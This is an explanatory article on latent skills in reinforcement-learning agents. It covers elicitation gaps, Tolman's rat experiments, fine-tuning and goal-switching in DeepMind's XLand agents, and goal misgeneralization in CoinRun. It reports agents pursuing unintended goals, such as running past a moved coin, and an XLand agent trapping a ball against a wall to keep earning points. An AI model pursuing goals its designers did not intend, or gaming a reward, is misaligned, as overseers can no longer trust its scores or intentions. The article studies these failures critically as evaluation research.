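# Latent skills in generalist agents: what fine-tuning and new goals reveal that zero-shot tests miss

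## How an agent's test score can fall short of its skill

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that observes an environment, such as a game or a simulated room, and chooses one action after another. A generalist agent can attempt many different tasks, usually because its developers trained it on a very large number of them. Researchers often measure how well such an agent does on a task it has never seen. That first score can be misleading, because some agents fail a new task when first tested and then master it after a little more training, a few more attempts or a clearer statement of the goal. DeepMind's XLand agents of 2021, which trained on a huge range of generated games, are an early example. A latent skill is one that a trained network already contains but does not show in a given test, so it can produce the same low score as a missing skill.

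### Training, goals and tests

Most of the agents in question learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a number. At each moment the environment is in some state $s$. The agent takes an action $a$, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that the designers set high for outcomes they want. The rule by which the agent picks an action from what it has observed is its policy, in symbols $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. One run from a starting position to an end (the agent reaches the goal, or time runs out) is an episode, which psychologists would call a trial. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

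$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t)\Big],$$

where $R(s_t)$ is the reward at time $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In modern agents the policy is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on its weights, often many millions of adjustable numbers. A training step is one adjustment of those weights. (Papers also count training in steps of the environment, one per action, so "a million steps" can mean two rather different amounts of practice.)

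A policy like this serves only the task whose rewards it was trained on. A goal-conditioned agent also receives a description of its goal, such as a sentence, a picture or a logical formula. Its policy becomes $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, so changing $g$ changes what the agent does without changing its weights. Giving a trained agent a new or better-stated goal in this way is called goal re-specification. It works only as far as training has linked descriptions to behaviour. A network may have everything it needs to stack blocks and still fail a block-stacking test because no description in its training resembled the one in the test.

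Developers reserve some tasks, called held-out tasks, for testing whether an agent can do more than repeat its training. The zero-shot score is the agent's score on a held-out task with no training, practice or examples on that task. Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further on one particular task, which changes its weights. Elicitation is any procedure meant to bring out the best performance an agent is capable of, including fine-tuning, rewording the goal and allowing extra attempts.

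Fine-tuning is an awkward way to test for latent skills because it can teach new skills as well as bring out existing ones. Psychologists faced a similar problem in experiments with rats almost a century ago.

### The rats that found food on day 11

Around 1930, many psychologists thought an animal learns its way through a maze only because food at the end strengthens the turns that led there. Edward Tolman disagreed. He and C. H. Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze once a day. The always-fed rats found food at the end of every run, the never-fed rats found none, and the late-fed rats found none until day 11, when food began to appear on every run. The maze was hard because swinging doors hid most of the junctions, and curtains kept a rat from seeing a dead end until it had already turned into it.

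Rats that were never fed and rats that were fed only from day 11 both improved somewhat without food. Once the late-fed rats got food, they caught up with the rats that had been fed from the start and even overtook them. Ormrod (2008), in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*, describes what should have happened if rats need food in order to learn. The always-fed rats should have improved, while the never-fed rats should have stayed as bad as they were on the first day. The late-fed rats should have stayed that bad until day 11, then improved as slowly as the always-fed rats had at the start.

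Patrick Carroll's teaching page *Psych in Real Life* puts numbers on the curves, as average wrong turns per run:

| Group | Day 1 | Day 11 | Day 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fed | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| Fed from day 11 | 30 | 16 | 5 |
| Never fed | 30 | 16 | 16 |

The drop comes on day 12 because the late-fed rats first got food at the end of the run on day 11. After that one meal, they performed much like rats that had been fed on eleven runs.

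Carroll's counts may well be running times under the wrong label. *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction*, a teaching sheet from Tufts University, has a graph credited to the 1930 paper with the same scale from 0 to 30, and its vertical axis is average running time. Times would be weaker evidence, because a rat may run faster simply because it expects food, whereas it is hard to make fewer wrong turns without having learned something about the route. The result doesn't depend on Carroll's numbers, though. Ormrod's graph, adapted from the same paper, plots wrong turns, and the late-fed rats catch up there too.

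The textbook chapter *Predictive Learning and Human Potential* explains why the sudden drop in errors means that the late-fed rats had been learning the maze all along. If they had learned nothing in their first ten days, their errors should have fallen gradually from day 11, as the always-fed rats' errors had from day 1. In Carroll's figures, the always-fed rats took about six runs to get from 16 errors to 5, and the late-fed rats took one. Tolman concluded that food had affected the rats' performance and not their learning. The term "latent learning" came from an earlier experimenter, Blodgett, who used it for any learning that does not show in performance.

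A standard objection is that the unfed rats may have had a reward. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (Robert Jensen, 2006) reviews 48 introductory psychology textbooks and lists among their persistent errors the claim that these experiments prove beyond doubt that learning needs no reinforcement. One possible reward is getting out of the maze, which the unfed rats did when they reached the empty goal box. This would also explain the modest improvement in the unfed groups.

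Ending exploration at the place where food will later be helps rats learn a maze, but it isn't necessary. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) describes an experiment by Karn and Munn in which rats explored an empty maze and were removed from arbitrary spots. They later learned the rewarded maze better than rats that had never explored it, though less well than rats whose exploration had always ended at the future food location. In *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, Philip Jensen (1957) let rats explore a maze freely for six hours over two days and also removed them from any point. These rats, too, had an advantage once food was introduced.

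Exactly what the rats had learned is less clear. When Philip Jensen repeated the procedure in a maze without dead ends, exploration gave no advantage, which he took as a sign that exploring rats mostly learn to avoid dead ends. Tolman himself thought that they build a map. Meehl and MacCorquodale proposed that the unfed rats acquire only a slightly stronger habit of turning the right way, which the expectation of food then multiplies into a large difference in behaviour. All three accounts imply that before day 11 the rats had learned something useful that their behaviour barely showed, and the comparison with trained agents depends only on this shared point.

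Past learning can even lower a first score. Menezes and colleagues also describe an experiment by Sutherland and Linggard in which rats swam to a platform hidden under water. Some had earlier experience of the platform in the wrong place. In the real test, these rats at first took longer than rats that had never seen the pool, but quickly overtook them after finding the right place. An observer who saw only the first few swims would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

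### Three explanations of a late success

An agent that scores low zero-shot but high later may already have had the skill and not used it. It may also have had only parts of the skill and learned the rest quickly, or it may have lacked the skill and learned it through the test procedure. Computer models of Tolman's maze include a fairly clear example of each case, and they are small enough that a researcher can inspect them to check which case applies.

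Take first a skill that is present and not called on. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, a paper of 2017, reports a simulation of Tolman's task in which an agent wanders at random through a small grid with no reward anywhere. While it wanders it learns what the field calls a successor representation, a table $M$ of how often it can expect to visit each location from where it is now, with later visits counting for less. In the notation of Menezes and colleagues, the value of taking action $a$ in location $s$ is then

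$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M(s, s', a)\, R(s'),$$

that is, the expected visits to each location $s'$ multiplied by the reward there, and added up. As long as $R$ is zero everywhere, every action has the value zero and nothing in the agent's behaviour gives away what is in the table. The experimenters then placed the agent repeatedly on one square and rewarded it there, without letting it travel to the square from anywhere else. This changed $R$ and left $M$ alone. On the first test afterwards the agent's values already picked out the shortest path from the start to the reward. It had needed to learn where the reward was, as the rats had, but it needed no practice at getting there.

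Menezes and colleagues give an example of the mixed case, in which part of the skill is in place before the reward appears and part is new. They replaced the table with neural networks and gave each agent 50 unrewarded episodes followed by 50 with a reward at the goal. After the unrewarded episodes, the networks had captured mainly which locations are next to each other. The representation of a path to the goal formed during the rewarded episodes. These agents reached the goal reliably sooner than agents that had not explored first.

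The agents without the exploration lacked the skill at first. Their networks started from random weights, and they learned everything they could do from the 50 rewarded episodes. By the end, both kinds of agent had mastered the maze and the insides of their networks looked much alike, although they had started from different points and learned at different speeds. A high final score is therefore no evidence about where the skill came from.

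The following sections group experiments by these three explanations. The boundaries between them are not sharp, partly because how much of a skill an agent has depends on how the skill is described. A rat that has learned the maze but has never found food in it has all of the skill "get to the far end" but only part of the skill "get to the food". It is also much harder to tell directly what a large network trained on thousands of tasks has learned, so most of the evidence has to come from comparisons, for instance with an untrained network that gets the same amount of practice.

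If a better-worded goal is enough to bring out a skill, anyone who can type that goal can use it, but a skill that takes long fine-tuning is available only to people with access to the weights, suitable training tasks and the computing power to use them.

### The elicitation gap

An assessor can put a number on how far a first score falls short without yet settling which explanation is right. Let $S_0$ be the agent's zero-shot score on a task. Let $S(e)$ be its score after an elicitation procedure $e$, and $c(e)$ what that procedure costs, in training steps, attempts, computing time or whatever else is scarce. For a stated budget $B$, the elicitation gap is

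$$G(B) = \max_{e\,:\,c(e) \le B} S(e) \;-\; S_0,$$

the best score that any affordable procedure reaches, minus the zero-shot score.

Suppose an agent completes 12 of 100 episodes of a held-out task when first tested, so $S_0$ is 12%. The assessor has a budget of one million training steps and tries three methods, each starting from the original agent. Rewording the goal raises the score to 20%. Ten practice attempts with the weights fixed raise it to 31%, and fine-tuning for the full million steps raises it to 74%. The gap at this budget is 74 − 12 = 62 percentage points. If the budget allowed no training, the best score would be 31% and the gap would be 19 points. Because the gap depends on the budget, it means very little unless the budget is reported with it.

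The gap as defined can't be negative, because doing nothing is always within the budget, and a larger budget can't shrink it. Since nobody tries every procedure in practice, the measured gap is usually a lower bound on the true one, provided the assessor retests the winning procedure on fresh episodes (the best of several noisy scores tends to be partly luck). The assessor also can't tell from the size of the gap whether the 62 points in the example came from a skill already in the network or from one it learned over a million steps of practice.

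## XLand: thirty minutes of fine-tuning on unseen games

In July 2021 a team at the AI laboratory DeepMind released agents that had been trained on hundreds of thousands of computer-generated games and could then play many games that were new to them. Most of the team's paper covers those zero-shot results, but a short experiment near the end tests fine-tuning. The team picked some of the new games, trained the finished agent on each for about half an hour, and compared its scores before and after. They also ran a from-scratch control, in which a fresh network got the same amount of training on the same task. The experiment measures an elicitation gap for one procedure and one training budget, and the control gives some idea of how much an untrained network would have learned in the same time.

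### Worlds, goals and co-players

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduces XLand, an environment where each task combines a world, a game and one or two co-players.

Each world is a walled, rectangular landscape that software assembles from tiles at several heights, with ramps between the levels. It contains black, purple and yellow cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs, which players can pick up, carry and throw. Each player also has either a freeze gadget, which holds an object still for five seconds, or a tagging gadget, which removes an object or a player for three seconds and then returns it to where it started. Each world has fixed terrain and fixed starting positions for players and objects, so every episode in the same world begins identically.

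The game gives each player a goal, built from simple relations that are either true or false at any moment. One thing can be near another (within a metre), on a floor of a certain colour, in view of another, or in a player's grip. The designers list 212 such relations, and a goal can also use their negations. Relations joined by "and" form an option, and options joined by "or" form a goal, for example "hold the purple sphere and be near the yellow cube, or see the opponent". If $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 when relation $j$ of option $i$ holds in state $s$, and 0 otherwise, the reward at that moment is

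$$r_g(s) = \max_i \min_j \phi_{ij}(s).$$

The minimum is 1 only if every relation in an option holds, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option is fully satisfied, so a player gets one point for every step on which its goal is satisfied. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes at normal speed. No score can exceed 900, and a player who needs 40 seconds to reach the goal can score at most 600.

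This small grammar can express hide-and-seek with only one relation per player. The seeker's goal is to see the opponent, and the hider's is not to be seen. With three options of three relations each, the grammar can express more than $10^{37}$ different two-player games.

Co-players are other policies with their own goals, which the agent can't see. Their behavior affects how hard a task is. For example, fetching a sphere is much harder when a co-player snatches whatever the agent picks up than when it stands still.

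At each step the agent gets a small first-person image, readings about the object it is holding, and an encoding of its own goal. It does not see its reward. The reward shapes the weights during training, but an agent under test has to work out from the images whether it has succeeded.

### Two hundred billion steps of practice

Random tasks make poor training material because most are too easy or too hard for any given agent. Random combinations of tasks and levels can also be impossible, and Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) still describe this as common in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*. Stooke and colleagues therefore filtered the tasks. The agent and a policy that acts at random each played ten episodes of every proposed task. The task went into training only if the agent did not already do well on it, the agent reliably beat the random policy, and the random policy scored little. Removing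 only the filter cut the agents' score on their harder games (the 10th percentile across games) by about 65%. Agents also trained in populations. When one agent was clearly better than another across the range of games, the weaker one took the stronger one's weights and a slightly altered copy of its settings, including the filter's thresholds.

The team trained five generations of such populations, and each generation after the first began by imitating the previous generation's best agent. The first two generations trained mainly to explore. They earned reward for satisfying a goal and then for undoing it, which pushed them to keep changing things. The later generations trained on the ordinary reward, with earlier agents among their co-players. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion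 steps on 3.4 million different tasks, made from about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds.

### Zero-shot scores and six failures

The main test used 11,746 generated tasks whose games and worlds the team had kept out of training. The final agent scored at least one point on 95% of them. Stooke and colleagues examined the rest and judged them impossible even for a human. They attributed some to a physics bug and most of the others to goals that required the agent to make a co-player hold an object or stand on a particular floor.

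Generated tasks are hard to interpret, so the team also wrote 42 by hand, again for testing only. They include hide-and-seek, capture the flag, king of the hill, a version of rock-paper-scissors with coloured spheres, and physical problems such as keeping a ball from rolling down a slope. Over all 42, the final agent averaged 585 points, or 65% of the maximum of 900. It scored on 36 of them and never on these six:

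| Task | What the agent had to do |
|---|---|
| Find Cube With Teaser | Reach a cube that is in view but has no direct path to it |
| Make Follow Easy | Lead a co-player, which follows it, onto a floor of a given colour |
| Make Follow Hard | The same, with a smaller and higher floor |
| Sheep Herder | Make another player stand near certain objects |
| Tool Use Climb 1 | Use objects to climb to a higher floor where the target is |
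| Tool Use Gap 2 | Reach an object on the far side of a wide gap |

According to the paper's abstract, the agent scores on every evaluation level a human could solve. That is true of the generated tasks but not of the hand-written ones, because at least one of those, Make Follow Easy, turned out to be solvable. Make Follow Easy also closely resembles the generated tasks that the team set aside as impossible, because both require getting another player onto a floor. Whether such a goal is possible depends on how the other player behaves.

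A pass on the other 36 tasks means little by itself, since one rewarded step in one episode is enough. On the rolling-ball task, the final agent of the fourth generation repeatedly lifted and dropped the ball, earning points while it was in the air. The fifth-generation agent also scored, but it threw the ball up the slope and then often stopped it from rolling by trapping it against a wall with its body, which earned points for the rest of the episode.

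The failures also need careful interpretation. The agent never reached the cube in Find Cube With Teaser, but it scored on Navigation With Teaser, a similar task with a coloured floor as the target, so it must have had some ability to make detours. It also scored on Tool Use Gap 1, which has a smaller gap than the task it failed. Stooke and colleagues report that agents facing a gap task walked into the chasm and stayed there. No training world had a place that players couldn't leave, so training had never penalised that mistake.

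The zero on Tool Use Climb 1 is even odder. *Did they or didn't they learn tool use*, a forum post on the results, points out that DeepMind's own videos show agents doing what this task seems to require. Stooke and colleagues describe one such episode, in which the agent had to get near a pyramid on a higher floor with no ramp. It circled the block and began throwing things about, and after about five seconds a slab landed with one end resting on the upper floor. The agent froze the slab in place and walked up it. The post suggests that the zero may be a typo, or that the agents can sometimes build one ramp but fail when a task needs several. The paper does report failures on tasks that need several ramps. It is also possible that success was rare and somewhat accidental, and that none occurred in the episodes behind the table. Stooke and colleagues don't give the number of those episodes,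 so we can't tell from the zero whether the agent never succeeds or succeeds once in a few hundred tries.

### Fine-tuning on single tasks

The team fine-tuned the final agent for 100 million steps on each of several of the hand-written tasks. They deliberately kept the set-up plain, with no population, task filter or tuning of settings. As a control, they trained a new network from scratch on each task for the same number of steps.

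Every fine-tuned agent scored higher than it had zero-shot. Stooke and colleagues give the average results as shares of 900 points, which convert as follows:

| Agent | Share of 900 | Points | Time with goal satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 9% | 81 | 11 seconds |
| Final agent, zero-shot | 39% | 351 | 47 seconds |
| Final agent, fine-tuned | 77% | 693 | 92 seconds |

The percentages understate how close the agents came to the best possible play. An agent scores 900 only if its goal is satisfied at every step, and on most tasks even a perfect player has to walk somewhere first. If the walk takes 20 seconds, perfect play earns 750 points, or 83% of 900. A fine-tuned score of 77% may therefore leave little room for improvement.

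On these tasks, the average elicitation gap at a budget of 100 million steps was at least 77 − 39 = 38 percentage points. Networks trained from scratch for the same time scored zero on more than half of the tasks. DeepMind overstates this result when it says they could not learn the tasks at all. Their average across all the tasks was 9%, so they must have averaged over 18% on the tasks where they did not score zero.

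Make Follow Easy is the only fine-tuned task that Stooke and colleagues discuss by name. The agent earns reward while its co-player stands on a particular floor, and the co-player's policy is to stay close to the agent. Zero-shot, the agent never earned reward. It can't see the co-player's goal, so it would have had to experiment to find out that the co-player follows it, and it didn't. Stooke and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others want and will do. After 100 million steps of training on the task, the agent consistently earned reward by drawing the co-player onto the floor.

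### Why 340% and a doubling can both be right

Stooke and colleagues also report that fine-tuning improved scores by 340% on average. That seems to clash with the rise from 39% to 77%, which is an improvement of only 97%. Both figures can be correct because they average different things. The 97% compares two averages, so tasks with many points dominate it. To get a figure like 340%, one works out the percentage improvement on each task and then averages those percentages, so a task that started near zero can dominate. Three invented tasks are enough to reproduce both figures:

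| Invented task | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 600 | 900% |
| B | 350 | 730 | 109% |
| C | 640 | 750 | 17% |
| Average | 350 (39%) | 693 (77%) | 342% |

Nearly all of the 342% comes from task A. If A had started at 30 points instead of 60, its improvement would have been 1,900% and the average would have risen to about 675%, although the agent would have gained only 30 more points.

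The percentage improvement is undefined when the starting score is zero, as it was for Make Follow Easy. Stooke and colleagues don't explain how they handled that task in the average. They may have left it out, or its measured score may have been slightly above zero in the episodes they used. They also don't say whether "an improvement of 340%" means 4.4 times the original score or 3.4 times. The 39% and 77% figures are much safer to quote.

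Even a rise from 39% to 77% doesn't show how many tasks went from failure to success, because points measure time spent with the goal satisfied, and a faster agent scores more. An agent that reaches its goal after 73 seconds and stays there gets about 351 points, and one that gets there after 28 seconds gets about 693. The whole average gain could in principle come from reaching the same goals sooner. That wasn't the case on at least one task, Make Follow Easy, but checking the others would require looking at the episodes.

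### Half an hour, or 154 days

The "30 minutes" in the paper is computing time. The training system processed about 50,000 steps per second, so the 100 million steps of fine-tuning took just over half an hour. That is 0.05% of the 200 billion steps in the final agent's earlier training. (DeepMind's chart for the same generation stops at 152 billion steps, which would make it 0.07%.) Fine-tuning therefore takes little extra compute for anyone who already has the agent and the hardware.

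The fine-tuning still involved a lot of practice. At 900 steps per episode, 100 million steps make about 111,000 episodes. At two minutes each, a player would need 154 days without a break to complete them. The agent's earlier training would take about 845 years at the same rate, so the fine-tuning can look brief by comparison.

Practice per task may be a better comparison. The final agent's 200 billion steps were spread over 3.4 million tasks, an average of about 59,000 steps, or 65 episodes, per task. Nothing in that training was as concentrated on a single game as fine-tuning was. During fine-tuning, the agent played one task about 111,000 times, roughly 1,700 times as often as the average training task.

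The comparison with Tolman's rats is therefore loose. The rats improved after a single rewarded run. If the XLand agent had started to score on Make Follow Easy after ten or a hundred episodes, that would have been good evidence that it already had nearly everything it needed before fine-tuning. Stooke and colleagues compare scores at the end of the 100 million steps and don't discuss how quickly they rose, so we can't tell from their account whether the scores jumped suddenly or climbed slowly.

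### How far the experiment can be trusted

The team picked fine-tuning tasks on which the agent was doing worse than usual. Its zero-shot average was 39% on those tasks and 65% on the full set of 42. That is reasonable if the aim is to see what fine-tuning can repair, but the size of the gain doesn't carry over to the other tasks. The full-set average was 585 points, so even a perfect 900 would be an improvement of only 54%.

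Stooke and colleagues also don't discuss how fine-tuning affected performance on any of the other five tasks on which the agent had never scored. Those tasks would have been the most informative. For instance, if the agent had learned to lead a follower but not to cross the wide gap, that would have suggested that leading was closer to what it could already do.

They mention no repeated runs either. Reinforcement learning can end well or badly depending on the random numbers it starts with, so a single run on a single task is weak evidence. Luck is unlikely to explain the overall gain, since the score rose on every task they fine-tuned, but it is harder to rule out for the success on Make Follow Easy and for the exact size of the gain on any other task.

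The from-scratch control is weaker than it looks. A fresh network has to learn to see and move from raw images before it can learn anything about followers. In a separate experiment with the full training method, fresh agents took 16 billion steps before they could score on 84% of the test tasks, 160 times as many steps as the control had. The control's failure at 100 million steps does show that the tasks are not easy and that the trained agent brought something useful to them, but that may have been only the ability to see and move. A better control would be a network that had already learned to see and move but had trained on few games. The team had suitable candidates, because it had saved 13 copies of the final-generation agent at intervals of 10 billion steps for other experiments. Fine-tuning each copy on Make Follow Easy would have shown how much the later training contributed.

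The agent was also fine-tuned on the same task it was tested on. The paper defines a task as having one world, and a world as having one starting arrangement, so the agent could have learned a route instead of a general way of leading a follower. Fine-tuning on Make Follow Easy and then testing on Make Follow Hard, where the floor is smaller and higher, could check this, but Stooke and colleagues report no such test.

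Fine-tuning also gives the agent information that it lacks in the zero-shot test. In that test, it gets no reward signal and has two minutes to discover how an unfamiliar co-player behaves. During fine-tuning, the reward adjusts its weights over 111,000 episodes with the same co-player. By the end, the weights can reflect facts that the agent could not have known at the start, however skilled it was, such as where the floor lies and that this co-player follows. A person told these facts beforehand would also find the task far easier.

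Hiding the reward may not matter much on familiar goals. Stooke and colleagues could usually tell from the network's internal activity whether the agent was in a rewarding state, so the network was recognising success from the images. But on Make Follow Easy the agent never reached a rewarding state, so it had no success to recognise.

The agent probably also had little practice at goals that require getting its co-player to a particular place. The filter admitted a task only if the agent reliably did better than random play, and an agent that can't steer its co-player will seldom do that on such goals. Co-players that follow were also uncommon. None could have had the explicit goal of staying near another player, because the 212 relations don't include one player being near another. The agent may still have met similar behavior, since a player whose goal is to see its opponent will often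 follow it.

To succeed at Make Follow Easy, the agent has to walk to the floor and stay there while the co-player catches up, and standing on a floor of a given colour is one of the basic goals in XLand. Fine-tuning may have taught the agent only to walk to the floor named in the goal, without understanding what the co-player was doing. Goal re-specification would be an easy way to test this. If the agent were given the goal of standing on that floor, without fine-tuning, the co-player should follow it there, which would satisfy the original goal. Stooke and colleagues don't report trying this, though they did switch the agent's goal mid-episode on simpler tasks, with co-players that stood still.

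## XLand and CoinRun: what a change of goal shows

Giving an agent a new goal, unlike fine-tuning it, doesn't change its weights. If the agent then does well, it must be using skills it already had and whatever it has seen in the current episode. The XLand team gave new goals to the same agent they fine-tuned.

### A new goal after one minute

Stooke and colleagues used 500 test tasks in which each goal is a single relation, such as being near a yellow cube. They gave the agent one goal for the first 450 steps, or one minute, then a different goal for another 900 steps, the length of a normal episode. They counted only the score from the second goal. The co-players did nothing throughout.

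On the same tasks, the team also tested an agent that acted at random and one whose memory they wiped when the goal changed, as if a new episode had begun. The agent that kept its memory did almost exactly as well as the one that lost it, even though the goal had never changed during a training episode.

The agent could have failed to adapt to the new goal. If the goal stays the same throughout every training episode, a network can succeed in training by reading it only once. Such a network would have kept pursuing the old goal after the change, and wiping its memory would have helped a lot.

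Stooke and colleagues suggest that the design of the network prevented this. The network has a recurrent memory, a list of numbers that it updates at every step and carries over to the next. The memory takes in the images and the readings about the held object, but not the goal. The goal comes in afterwards, through what the team calls the goal-attention module. Leaving out some details, and writing $o_t$ for the observation, $h_t$ for the memory and $g_t$ for the goal at time $t$,

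$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi\big(\,\cdot \mid \mathrm{att}(h_t, g_t)\big).$$

The function att (for attention) uses the goal as a query. It gives more weight to the parts of the memory that match the query, and the policy uses the result to pick an action. The module itself keeps nothing from one step to the next.

Suppose the first goal is to hold the purple sphere, and the agent is carrying the sphere when the new goal arrives: be near the yellow cube. The memory contains traces of the last minute's images, perhaps including a yellow cube beside a ramp. The query now concerns the cube, so the module draws out whatever the memory has about it, and the agent can set off for the ramp. It has no stored copy of the old goal to overwrite. If it never saw a yellow cube, it has to search, just as it would in a new episode. (The separation isn't perfect. The network also receives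 the agent's last action, and the old goal decided where the agent went and what it saw.)

The agent had also practised something close to switching. Many XLand goals have several options, and at each step the module estimates how well the agent would do by pursuing each one. In one episode, the agent had picked up a black pyramid and was looking for a way to an orange floor to satisfy one option. After about 2.5 seconds, a yellow sphere came into view. The estimate for another option, getting the pyramid near the sphere, rose sharply, and the agent took the pyramid there instead. So it could already change course mid-episode, though not in response to a new instruction.

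The team's explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. They trained agents with a simpler network in place of the module, which lowered scores on the harder games by about 30%, but they don't report changing those agents' goals mid-episode.

The experiment is weak evidence of any unsuspected skill, because the new goals were of a familiar kind. XLand's relations and their negations allow at most 424 goals this simple, and the agent trained on so many games that it had probably practised nearly all of them. The test worlds were new, but the test games were new only in how they combined the players' goals, and the co-player's goal makes no difference when the co-player does nothing. The agent can evidently switch between skills it already has. To reveal a latent skill, the team would have needed a task that the agent failed when given one goal and passed when given a better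 one.

### CoinRun: competent play with a poor score

Many agents have no goal input, so an assessor can't reword a goal description or search over goal vectors. The assessor can still change the task and watch what the agent does.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. The character starts at the far left of each level, and a coin lies at the far right. Some of the obstacles in between move, and touching any of them is fatal. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character dies or takes the coin, or after 1,000 steps.

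In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward, and the agents had learned to go right. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for a goal its designers didn't intend.

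If the coin is halfway along, an agent may clear every obstacle, reach the end wall and jump up and down there until time runs out. It scores zero, the same as an agent that walks into the first monster. Counting how often each agent reaches the end distinguishes them, so Langosco and colleagues recorded dying or getting stuck separately from reaching the end without the coin.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way, for 200 million steps, and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. They compared it with a policy that ignores the screen and picks at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. This blind policy got the coin in 55.50% of levels and the trained agent in 59.13%, so on this measure the training seems to have helped very little. With so many levels, chance is unlikely to explain the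 difference, but Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent may have gained those 3.63 points only by avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck.

Other controls also suggest that agents collect the moved coin mostly by accident. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with an invisible coin, and the agents scored nearly the same as when they could see it. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained were slightly more responsive to the coin, missing it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

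To test whether the agent was heading for the end wall or simply going right, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character can pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and kept going right every time. Its critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, would have wrongly suggested that the wall was the goal. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and a coin in view made no noticeable difference to them.

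In CoinRun, a little variety in training greatly reduces the problem. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it much more reliably, and more variety helped further. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level. Agents that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in a maze needed more variety. The cheese was always somewhere in a region at the top right, and the agents kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

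Varying the levels from the start of training produced different agents, so these results don't show whether the original agent could have collected a moved coin. A better test is to train the original agent a little further, and Armstrong and colleagues did something like this. Their agent explored 50 of the changed levels without reward. An algorithm then proposed two goals that fitted the original training, reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin, and a person picked getting the coin. After 100,000 more steps of training towards that goal, 0.05% of the number in the original training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

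That is an elicitation gap of at least 12.57 points, which suggests that the agent had to learn little more than what the coin was for. The evidence isn't strong, though, because Armstrong and colleagues were promoting their company's proprietary algorithm and report no from-scratch control. That control matters because a fresh network could reach an expected score of about 55% by learning only to press right.

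Whether such training reveals a skill or teaches one depends partly on definitions. Shah and colleagues call a model capable of a task if people can tune it to do the task well in little time compared with training from scratch. By that standard, the CoinRun agent was probably capable of collecting moved coins all along. But the definition, which they call provisional, doesn't specify how quick the tuning has to be or distinguish a skill the network learns fast from one it already had.

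### Recognising skill behind the wrong goal

An assessor who doesn't know what an agent is aiming for can still look for signs that it is aiming for something. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$ through an environment. Either the agent was pursuing some goal $R$, or it was a "device" $d$, which reacts to what is in front of it by a fixed rule. The probabilities of the path under the two explanations are

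$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

where $\eta$ gives each goal or device its probability before anyone has seen the path. If the first sum is larger and the reward is low, they call the failure goal misgeneralization.

They tried the formula on a 20 by 20 grid, using paths they generated with simple rules. Some paths led directly to where the goal had been before the team moved it. These were millions of times more probable under the first explanation than under the second. Other paths imitated an agent that has memorised one route and wanders at random when it starts anywhere else. For these, the probability that the agent had a goal was about 7%. The method needs a list of every goal worth considering, and in large environments the sums soon become impossible to compute. For CoinRun, the team had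 to guess likely goals and test them one by one.

A score worse than chance is a simpler sign. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too. It skilfully got round the obstacles but kept losing points, even though it could see its reward falling. An agent that did nothing would usually have scored 0 or 1, so ranking agents by score alone would have put the skilful one last. When the team turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one spot, which looks much more like a real loss of ability.

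### Objects the agent passed but never had to find

The CoinRun agents had a skill that their score did not reflect. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) examines a different problem. While pursuing one goal, a network may encounter all the information it needs for a new goal and still be unable to use it.

One experiment follows Tolman's work with rats. Each maze contains 20 objects, and a cue tells the agent which one to reach. The agent sees only the 5-by-5 grid of squares around it. During training, 15 of the objects in each maze served as targets. The other five, which differed from maze to maze, never did, so the agents passed them many times without ever having to go to them.

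After training, the agents could reach the 15 familiar targets from new starting points, so they had learned to navigate the space. They did much worse on the other five, and may have reached some of those only by exploring until they found them. This happened both with agents trained by reinforcement learning from images and with agents trained to imitate the best routes. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the gap to what training rewards. If an agent walks past a red sphere on its way to a blue pyramid, training makes the steps towards the pyramid more likely, but nothing pushes the weights to record how to reach the sphere.

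XLand's goal-change experiment is a small version of the same test. The agent that kept its memory had already spent a minute in the world. If it had learned where things were while pursuing the first goal, as Tolman's rats did, keeping the memory should have helped with the second, but it made almost no difference. Many of the goals may have been too easy for a minute's exploration to matter, or confusion left over from the old goal may have cancelled out the benefit. But the memory may also have held little about objects that didn't matter at the time. When Stooke and colleagues examined the network's internal activity, they found no sign that it tracked all the relations in its goal, including those in options it wasn't pursuing.

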